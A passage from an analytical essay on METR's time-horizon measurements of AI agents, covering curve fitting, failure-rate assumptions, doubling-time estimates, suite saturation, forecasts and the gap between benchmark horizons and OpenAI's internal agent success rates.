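| 50% horizon | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 26% | 9% |
| 80% horizon | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% horizon | about 9 minutes | about 21 minutes |
| 99% horizon | about half a minute | about 2 minutes |

The curves agree at 50% because the example starts both of them there. METR provides better evidence that the 50% figure holds up when the curve changes. It fitted eleven alternative curves to the results of Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice of curve because its horizon was so close to the length of the longest tasks. The 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Other models' horizons generally varied less.

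METR also checked which curves best predicted an agent's results on a task family left out of the fitting. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the agents did best. Estimating a separate slope for each agent apparently added more noise than information. This is a reason to distrust 80% horizons in particular, because the gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons depends entirely on the slope of its curve.

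The 25 minutes in the example comes from a fitted curve, not from a direct count of passes on 25-minute tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* refitted a logistic curve to the same release of METR's data and found a steeper slope for GPT-5, which put the 80% horizon at about 29% of the 50% horizon instead of 18%. With a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 39 minutes instead of 25. METR's old penalty on steep slopes probably explains some of the difference.

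### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

Ord offered the constant rate as a starting assumption and noted that it didn't fit METR's data on people. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant rate, they would have succeeded on only 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

Hamilton (2026) tested a more general curve, the Weibull, which survival researchers use when the risk of failure can change over time. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

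*P*(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*)

When *κ* is 1, this is Ord's half-life curve. When *κ* is below 1, the success rate falls more slowly on long tasks, as it would if an agent became less likely to fail in each minute the longer it had gone without failing. Hamilton estimated a *κ* of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. At twice the 50% horizon, the chance of success is 25% with a constant failure rate (*κ* = 1), 35% with a *κ* of 0.6, and 41% with the human *κ* of 0.37.

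Every model in Hamilton's analysis had a *κ* below 1. This led Ord to withdraw the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and conclude that agents' failure rates fall as a task proceeds. If so, an agent with the same 50% horizon as a person would do better than the person on short tasks and worse on very long ones.

That conclusion needs an assumption that is probably false, namely that tasks of the same length are equally hard. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent's failure rate never changes during any task. Its results would be:

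| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Two attempts both pass, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% | under 0.1% | 25% | 12.5% |

If an agent with a 58% success rate on one-hour tasks had a single constant failure rate, it would pass only about 1% of eight-hour tasks. Here it passes 25%. At these lengths, the agent has already stopped passing the hard tasks, and nearly all of its remaining successes are on easy ones. An analyst who saw only the "all tasks" column would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

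Ord's first paper mentioned this possibility in a footnote. In November 2026, Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proved that any Weibull or logistic horizon curve is compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task, as long as tasks differ enough in difficulty. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between the explanations, because they predict exactly the same curve.

Tasks of equal length seem to differ a great deal in how hard they are for agents. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of agent-task pairs, the agent's attempts either all passed or all failed. If each agent's success rate depended only on how long the task takes a human, the fitted curves would have produced about 60%.

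Zhao gets around this problem by using these repeated attempts. In the table, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed is 45%, the same as the chance that a single attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. The two rates match in every row. If the failure rate is constant, a second attempt adds as much risk as doubling the length of the task. If the rate fell during a task, the second half of a longer task would be less risky than a fresh attempt, so the tester would have to more than double the length to find a matching success rate. If the rate rose, the matching task would be less than twice as long.

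Zhao applied this test to METR's public records and found no model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the first release of the data, the intervals indicated a rising rate. Zhao compared attempts from different batches for this result, since a single server fault could cause all the attempts launched together to fail. The results on the larger suite were less consistent. Three of the five strong models with enough data again showed a rising rate, but when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten strong models did.

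The method assumes that attempts don't influence one another, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short task that continues for longer. The last assumption can't be tested with METR's data, because no task in the suite comes in several lengths. If long tasks differ in kind from short ones, Zhao's result might mean only that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need. An experiment could settle this by cutting the same projects off at several points and running an agent many times on each version.

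So far, there is no good evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Whether the risk changes during a task doesn't affect the 50% horizon, which is calculated only from the success rate at each task length. It matters to a supervisor deciding when to check an agent's work. If failures came mostly at the start, one early check would catch many of them, but if they became more frequent, the supervisor should check more often towards the end.

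### What a doubling is worth

Both the logistic curve and the Weibull alternative assume that difficulty rises smoothly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in their reanalysis by replacing log₂ *t* in the logistic formula with a function that never fell but could rise steeply at some task lengths and gently at others. All the models shared this function. In the fuller of their two versions, each task also had its own difficulty, which could be higher or lower than its length suggested.

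The function was close to a straight line except for the flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes. To check that they weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the statistical models on four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both versions beat a straight-line fit on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the refit changes the estimates for earlier models more than those for current ones.

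Because of the flat stretch, equal multiples of the horizon are not equal amounts of progress. A horizon is the task length at which the difficulty equals an agent's ability, so where difficulty hardly rises with length, a small gain in ability makes the horizon much longer. For example, when the best horizon rose from 4 minutes to 15, models' success rates at every task length changed much less than in other jumps of a similar size on the chart.

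Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects more broadly that benchmark results may show only that one model is better than another, and not by how much. Nguyen and Fithian's refit partly answers this for METR's suite, since it shows where a given multiple is worth less. But their difficulty scale measures changes in the odds of passing these tasks, so two equal steps on it could still differ enormously in what they let someone do with the model.

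Their model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. When they rescaled these scores to fit on METR's chart, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.996. The horizons from their own refit matched METR's less well. METR's figures may therefore work better as a ranking of general ability on the suite than as a literal measurement of minutes.

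Nobody knows whether the function stays straight for tasks longer than those in the 228-task suite, the longest of which take about 30 hours. Another flat stretch there would make modest improvements look dramatic, and a steep one would make real gains look small. Evaluators with longer tasks could check by plotting difficulty against human time in the same way. They could also report an agent's success rates at a few fixed lengths, such as one hour and eight hours, because the meaning of those rates doesn't depend on the function's shape.

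### Comparing agents with people's success rates

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with people instead of with a fixed success rate. It fits the same logistic curve to METR's human attempts, and the horizon is the task length at which the agent's curve crosses the human one. The agent is more reliable than the people on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

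Setting the two formulas equal gives the crossing point, with the subscripts *a* for the agent and *p* for people:

log₂ *t* = (*β*ₐ log₂ *h*ₐ − *β*ₚ log₂ *h*ₚ) / (*β*ₐ − *β*ₚ)

The people had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's, but their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer (a slope of 0.38, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5). The two curves cross at about 4.5 hours, roughly twice GPT-5's 50% horizon.

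Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of about 0.40, almost the same as the people's, so the formula's denominator was close to zero. Its horizon on this measure came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released shortly before it, had a horizon of 440 minutes. The essay warns against taking the larger figure seriously, and also shows that the result depends heavily on how well the people perform. METR's human curve gives a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would have managed 50%, Opus 4.5's horizon falls to 36 minutes.

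A measure is of no use for a release decision if one plausible change to the human data can move it from 800,000 years to 36 minutes. It is more useful to compare human and model success rates at task lengths people have actually attempted. On an eight-hour task, the human curve gives a success rate of about 30% and GPT-5's curve gives 26%. These figures don't depend on where two nearly parallel lines meet, and a reader can easily adjust them for people who gave up early.

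### Horizons at 80%, 99% and beyond

The further the success rate is from 50%, the more the horizon depends on assumptions, and this is already a problem at 80%. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long. With that much variation, an 80% horizon can mean either the length at which an agent passes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it passes a randomly drawn task 80% of the time. The two are the same at 50%, because the easier and harder tasks balance out. At 80%, the harder tasks lower the success rate more than the easier ones raise it, because a rate of 80% has little room to rise.

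For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first definition gave about 21 minutes and the second about 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. Anyone deciding whether to give an agent a new task needs the second definition, because they don't know in advance whether the task is unusually hard. METR staff who replied to Moss agreed, but said their method was already closer to that definition because it pools every attempt at tasks of a given length. A statistician who works with METR had also built a statistical model using the second definition, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's published ones. Moss's estimates may be too low because many human times are rough guesses, and errors in those times look like variation in difficulty. Readers should still treat an 80% horizon as more uncertain than its published interval suggests.

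Almost no results constrain the curve at 99%. A Weibull curve that matches the logistic curve at GPT-5's published 50% and 80% horizons would put its 99% horizon at about 14 seconds, half the logistic figure. Fits to full sets of results can disagree by much more. Ord gives a case in which the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the logistic one. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven of the 14 models, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

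The logistic curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR notes that when an agent gets better at tasks it passes only 20% of the time, its estimated 80% horizon can fall even if its performance on easier tasks hasn't changed. Fitting a more flexible curve would require more tasks.

The alternative is to measure high reliability directly. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. A perfect score on 100 tasks would be weak evidence, because an agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% would pass all 100 more than a third of the time, but would pass 300 in a row only 5% of the time. If each range spans a doubling in task length, there are ten ranges between one minute and about 16 hours. The suite would then need 3,000 tasks, compared with the 228 in Time Horizon 1.1.

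Nearly all of those tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% have broken scorers or impossible instructions, even a perfect agent passes only 98%, and every model's 99% horizon is zero. METR later removed almost 9% of the tasks in its first suite. Diversity is just as important, because 300 similar tasks could all omit the situation that makes the agent fail.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at 50% and 80%. That is a reasonable guess about the trend, but a forecast also needs a starting horizon, and the estimate of that horizon at 99% could be wrong by a factor of 20.

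Evaluators concerned about one fixed dangerous procedure can have the agent attempt it 300 times and count the failures. The UK AI Security Institute paid roughly $10 an attempt for its security tasks, and at that price 300 attempts would cost about $3,000. The result would apply only to that procedure and setup, but it would be based on observed attempts instead of the far end of a fitted curve.

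## How fast the measured horizon has grown

The record-setting models lie close to a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart of horizons against release dates, and the line's slope gives the doubling time. METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen from about seven months in 2025 to under four. Some of that fall is due to better models, but METR also changed its tasks and the period it looked at.

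### From seven months to 3.6

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best public model then had a horizon of about an hour. In January 2026, after moving to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, METR put the doubling time for models released since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9. By then public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

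A doubling time of *d* months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so differences that look small in months become large:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| November 2026, slow end of the interval | 4.9 months | about 5-fold |
| November 2026, central estimate | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
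| November 2026, fast end of the interval | 2.1 months | about 50-fold |

In a year, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 150 hours at the slow end of the interval and about 1,400 hours at the fast end. Anyone planning precautions a year ahead needs the interval as much as the central estimate.

Two of METR's measurements give a rough estimate of the growth rate without a fitted line. METR reported a horizon of one hour and, 20 months later, one of 27 hours. That is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about 7 hours. The two measurements come from different task suites, but a change of tasks seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

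### How much of the change came from the tasks

METR's January revision shows how much changing the tasks can affect a measured trend, because METR ran some of the same models on both the old and new suites. On the old suite, the horizon doubled 5.1 times, from 8.5 minutes for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later. On the new suite, it doubled 6.5 times, from 3.6 minutes to 320. The doubling time between the two models fell from 4.7 months to 3.7, mainly because METR had changed the tasks.

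The fitted doubling time for models since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. The new figure is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval covers what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR notes that the two suites overlap substantially. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. It had little room to change because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

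The estimated doubling time depends even more on the starting year than on the suite. On Time Horizon 1.1, it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between these two and within METR's January interval for models since 2023, which was 107 to 161 days. So the drop from 4.3 months to 3.6 isn't good evidence that growth sped up during 2026. There is much stronger evidence that growth has been faster since 2023 than before.

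Estimates for short periods are unstable because few models set records in a year or two. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Five months later, METR's old suite gave 109 days for all models since 2024, shorter than either earlier figure because of a few strong releases at the end of 2025.

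Errors in human times could also steepen the line. METR estimated that 80% of the task lengths its researchers had guessed were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than listed, since overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models more than those of weaker ones. METR's rough correction lowered the best horizons by about 30%, although anything from no reduction to 60% was plausible. A 30% reduction removes half a doubling out of the 6.5 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which would lengthen the doubling time by about 8%. This is consistent with ErnestScribbler's finding that the trend is more robust than the horizons.

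### Time Horizon 1.1 runs out of hard tasks

Saturation was a larger problem in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task in Time Horizon 1.1. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the rate METR reported in November.

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. Taken literally, the two results imply a doubling every two months. But when the public tasks were excluded, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to just over 7 hours, while most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. If Opus 4.5's horizon stayed at about five hours, the doubling time between the two models would be nearly five months. Both figures are poor measures of how fast models were improving that winter.

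When METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours. So a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths do not alone explain the long horizons. With this suite, METR could still tell that these models were much stronger than those of 2024, but no longer by how much.

By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was past the 16 hours at which METR's measurements became unreliable. METR also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon, and warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. The trend is based on record-holding models, so a missing model near the top can shift it.

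The longer tasks in TH2 fixed the most basic fault, because a model with a 27-hour horizon again fails many of them. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, overstated the result by describing it as about a full working week, when 27 hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days. The 27-hour figure is also uncertain, because most human times in the new suite are estimates.

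TH2 may not stay reliable for long. The old suite became unreliable at about half the length of its longest task. If the same happens to TH2, it will become unreliable at around 107 hours, two doublings above 27 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models released in the spring of 2027 would reach that point. This estimate is crude because it depends on how many very long tasks the suite contains, but it suggests that METR needs the next suite soon.

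### Two hundred hours by July 2027

Kinniment and colleagues give a naive extrapolation in which the horizon reaches 200 hours in July 2027. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(200 / 27) = 2.9

At 3.6 months each, 2.9 doublings take 10.4 months. METR's chart places each horizon at the model's release date, so that period starts then. The forecast is consistent with a 27-hour model released in about early September 2026, because 10.4 months later is July 2027. Counting from the November publication date instead would give early October 2027.

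From the same starting point, the projected date is March 2027 with a 2.1-month doubling time and November 2027 with a 4.9-month one. An error in the starting horizon would shift all these dates. If the true horizon in September was 13.5 hours rather than 27, one more doubling would be needed, and the July date would move to late October or early November.

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. After Opus 4.6, Cotra called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours on similar software tasks, if anyone could measure it. The November result of 27 hours is close to the original forecast. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed the tasks in between and the 27 hours applies only to public models, but it does show the danger of revising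 a forecast sharply after one noisy measurement near the top of a saturated suite.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how AI is speeding up AI research from inside one developer. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

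Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the argument into three links. Better models must supply more research labour, that labour must increase total research effort, and the extra effort must produce better models. Davidson found strong new evidence for the first link. The second is weaker because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and more labour can't replace it indefinitely. A twofold speed-up without a computing bottleneck counts against the view that computing power already severely limits research, but a bottleneck could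 still appear later. The third link looks somewhat stronger than before, though some recent progress may have come from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, rather than from greater research effort.

The horizon data don't yet show that the pace has doubled. If the 4.3-month doubling time had halved, it would now be about 2.1 months, at the very edge of the November interval. A trend line that includes earlier models would make a recent change look smaller, and Anthropic's internal comparison used a different measure of capability. The horizon data are therefore compatible with Anthropic's result but don't independently confirm it.

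There is also a theoretical reason to expect the trend to steepen. A system that could do any intellectual task a person can do would have no finite horizon, so if such a system is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. METR accepts this argument but says there is little data on how growth would accelerate, and forecasts depend heavily on this.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then form a series that adds up to 3.6 / 0.1, or 36 months, after which the horizon is infinite. Starting from 27 hours, different assumptions give:

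| Each doubling takes | Months to 200 hours | Months to 2,000 hours | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 11.4 | 29.1 | never |
| the same time | 10.4 | 22.4 | never |
| 10% less time | 9.4 | 17.3 | 36 |
| 20% less time | 8.6 | 13.5 | 18 |

All four paths reach 200 hours within three months of one another, but they reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, almost 16 months apart. We would therefore learn little about which path we are on by observing the next two or three doublings, given how imprecise each measurement is.

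### Reasons to expect slower growth, or none to speak of

Part of the recent growth may come from developers shifting training compute to reinforcement learning, which they can do only once. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can raise that amount fiftyfold without using more compute overall. Once reinforcement learning takes half the compute, its share can at most double, and further growth has to come from increasing the total. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, which fits this explanation. But better training methods could also have raised the long-term growth rate as well as producing a jump, and the acceleration would fit that too.

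Learning from longer tasks also takes more compute, because an attempt at a 200-hour task may use far more tokens than an attempt at a one-hour task and still produce only one pass or fail. Developers can get around this by scoring intermediate steps or relying on skills that carry over from short tasks, and there is no sign so far that task length has slowed them down. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on work inside AI companies are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend, but that is a separate question from whether the benchmark trend will slow.

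Growth could also follow an S-shaped curve that levels off. METR doesn't fit one because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. This is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but one could still exist. METR's 2025 comparison found that an exponential fitted horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date.

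Some people would rather not extrapolate at all, and they have a strong case for very long horizons, because the trend line can be extended to 6,000 hours without anyone deciding what a 6,000-hour task is. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. None of METR's tasks involve repeated human interaction, so its data can't show which reading is right. Most projects that last months also involve collaboration, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained.

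Even without faster research, the horizon could reach 200 hours well before the projected date of July 2027 if task difficulty levels off somewhere between 30 and 200 hours, as Nguyen and Fithian found it does between 2 and 30 minutes.

The 200-hour forecast is still useful enough to plan new tests around, because it covers fewer than three doublings and ends at a task length for which METR has tasks. A forecast of when agents will complete tasks that take a person a year is mostly a guess about the shape of the growth curve.

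### Trends in other kinds of work

In 2025, METR compared several fields to find out whether software was unusual. It found similar exponential trends elsewhere but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The 40- to 100-fold gap between software tasks and screen tasks is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons kept doubling every 4.3 months, screen tasks would be about two years behind software.

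OSWorld 2.0 suggests that a large gap between desktop and software horizons remained in 2026. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed less than a quarter of the desktop tasks that take people under 45 minutes, so their 50% horizons on desktop tasks must have been well below 45 minutes. Mythos Preview's software horizon was more than 15 hours. The comparison is rough because the models differ and OSWorld 2.0 requires an agent to get every checkpoint right.

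Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures, including its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found a clear speed-up but warns that this may not be general. Few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models to show a change in trend, and those that do tend to be in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

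Mathematics and software engineering have different leading models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI, 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and a record 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering against Fable 5.1's 167. A trend that follows the best software model can therefore miss a large advance in another field, and the best model overall may not set the horizon record.

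Nobody has a doubling time for work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that on METR's task of designing an AI evaluation, the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A rate of growth can't be calculated from two verbal grades, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

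Progress in cyberattacks has been easier to see. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended simulated company network. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network unaided in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

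The network was hardened, and its designers had not deliberately included a way in. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show how often they would succeed from the planned starting point. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why the newer models did so much better.

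These results don't convert into a doubling time either, because they come from two networks of unknown relative difficulty. Steady improvement can also produce a sudden jump from no successes to all successes, since a small gain in reliability per step greatly raises the chance of completing a long attack. For someone setting precautions, the eight months between the two results may matter more than any fitted rate. A developer that judged a model's cyber risk by its failure on the hardest network in the summer would have needed to revise that judgment by the end of the year.

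## Checking benchmark horizons against real work

An agent with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks should finish most jobs that take a person an afternoon. If its success rate falls with task length as it did for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, it should pass 79–86% of tasks that take about three hours and 71–78% of those that take about six. These predictions apply to benchmark tasks, which come with clear instructions and a scorer. In ordinary work, the request is often vague, other people are involved, and nobody can say exactly what a correct answer looks like. Agents have done much worse on such work than their horizons would suggest, though part of the difference comes from how people measured it.

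### What benchmark tasks leave out

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are so contrived that its results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. The argument rests partly on five differences between the tasks and real work that Kwa and colleagues had listed themselves. Code can score every task, and the agent never has to work with or against anyone else. Few tasks limit a resource such as money or computing time, few penalize a single mistake, and little changes unless the agent changes it.

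An agent could be excellent at programming and still fail at a task like the following. A manager asks a researcher to find out why a training run has got worse. The colleague who changed the data is away, and another team has booked half of the computers. A careless restart would overwrite the only saved copy. Someone else merges new code halfway through the search, and there may be no way to be sure the explanation is right.

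In the 2025 paper, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result. But a success rate means little without the length of the tasks, and the best horizon when these models came out was about an hour. Witkin also argues that if specialists would do the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, those tasks are shorter than METR believes and horizons have grown more slowly. That could be true. But Witkin also points out that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Removing that time would shorten the short tasks most, which would make the growth look faster.

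One reader replied that critics should predict how far the results will carry over to real work, so that later data can be used to test those predictions. OpenAI has since published such data.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, the company estimated how often coding agents finish the tasks its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the rates at which agents finished without human intervention:

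| Estimated human time | Benchmark prediction from a 27-hour horizon | OpenAI, March | OpenAI, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 79–86% | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 71–78% | 13% | 35% |

The 27-hour horizon is for the best public model METR tested, and OpenAI's researchers may have used a different one. That can't explain much of the gap, because an agent with half that horizon should still pass 71–78% of the tasks in the first row.

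The September instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company made these estimates. An AI agent read the records of researchers' sessions and judged whether each task had succeeded. Task length was an estimate of how long a person would take, because nobody had timed people doing the tasks. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and any point on its charts with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The company had updated its method by November, so some of these details may have changed.

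Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes much of the work that is hardest to check. If so, even these figures overrepresent work that is easier to check, and agents could have done worse across everything the researchers gave them.

On the other hand, the figures count only unassisted success. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who sees an agent going slightly wrong has good reason to correct it at once, and the task then no longer counts, even if the agent would have recovered. The difference between assisted and unassisted work also explains how OpenAI could announce in the same report that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks of a few days, since the intern works under human direction.

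Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing serving code, which runs finished models. An average over such different tasks depends heavily on the mix. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks and the rest involved serving code, the average would rise from 30% to 47% even if no agent improved.

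Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI found that monitoring was among the uses that grew most between January and August. Researchers also learn which requests are hopeless and stop making them, which raises the success rate. But people attempt harder tasks as agents improve, which lowers it. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of how people used OpenAI's Codex in the first half of 2026, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these effects was larger within each band of task lengths, and OpenAI cautioned that the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

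To separate the two, OpenAI could keep a sample of the March requests, with the files as they were then, and run the October agents on them. The requests would eventually become outdated, but over seven months the comparison would show how much of the rise came from the agents.

### How large the gap is

Naam, a writer on technology, argues from these data that the well-known charts of AI progress are wrong. The argument compares the companies' internal horizons with horizons that people have inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It also uses AI 2027, a published scenario of very fast progress. Naam gives these ratios at 80% success:

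| Benchmark or forecast horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the ECI score of the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Inferred for the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

Only the first row compares like with like. The second row measures the error of a forecast, and the third row can compare one company's model with another company's workplace.

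The inferred horizon in the last row is 26.7 hours, so OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% must be about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. The October figures for OpenAI roughly agree, since a logistic curve through 46% and 35% at the midpoints of the first and second bands, respectively, has an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

METR's 27 hours is a horizon for 50% success, so it does not measure the same thing as the 26.7 hours. Estimates of GPT-5's 80% horizon range from 18% to 29% of its 50% horizon. If the same holds for the newest models, METR's measurement implies an 80% horizon of about 5 to 8 hours, which is 24 to 39 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's ratio of 33 therefore looks reasonable, while the ratio of 133 is probably due in large part to the conversion from ECI.

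The gap is much smaller at 50%. The curve through OpenAI's October figures has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, and METR's 27 hours is 12 times that. The hardest tasks pull an 80% horizon down much further than a 50% one, as they do on benchmarks. The 33-fold gap at 80% is the relevant one for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, but the 12-fold gap is a better guide to how far agents are from doing this work at all.

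Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% grew slowly between June and October. This claim depends just as much on the success rate. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Fitting the same curve to the March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, so the 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months but close to the slow end of METR's interval. These two bands can't show how much the 80% horizon grew, because rounding alone could put it anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 12 to 21 in October. These comparisons hold only if researchers gave agents similar tasks in both months.

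### Objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that ECI may be the wrong index to convert into a time horizon. ECI covers mathematics as well as software, and Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scores higher overall than on software engineering, so a horizon inferred from its overall score will be somewhat too long. This can't account for most of a 33-fold gap, since METR's direct measurement leads to a similar ratio.

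Another objection is that the internal figures come from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's agents might do much better on the same kind of work. Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates, and its redactions to METR's assessment leave outsiders with little evidence. Naam reasonably asks it to publish more. But even a large lead for Anthropic wouldn't explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse at work than their own benchmark scores imply.

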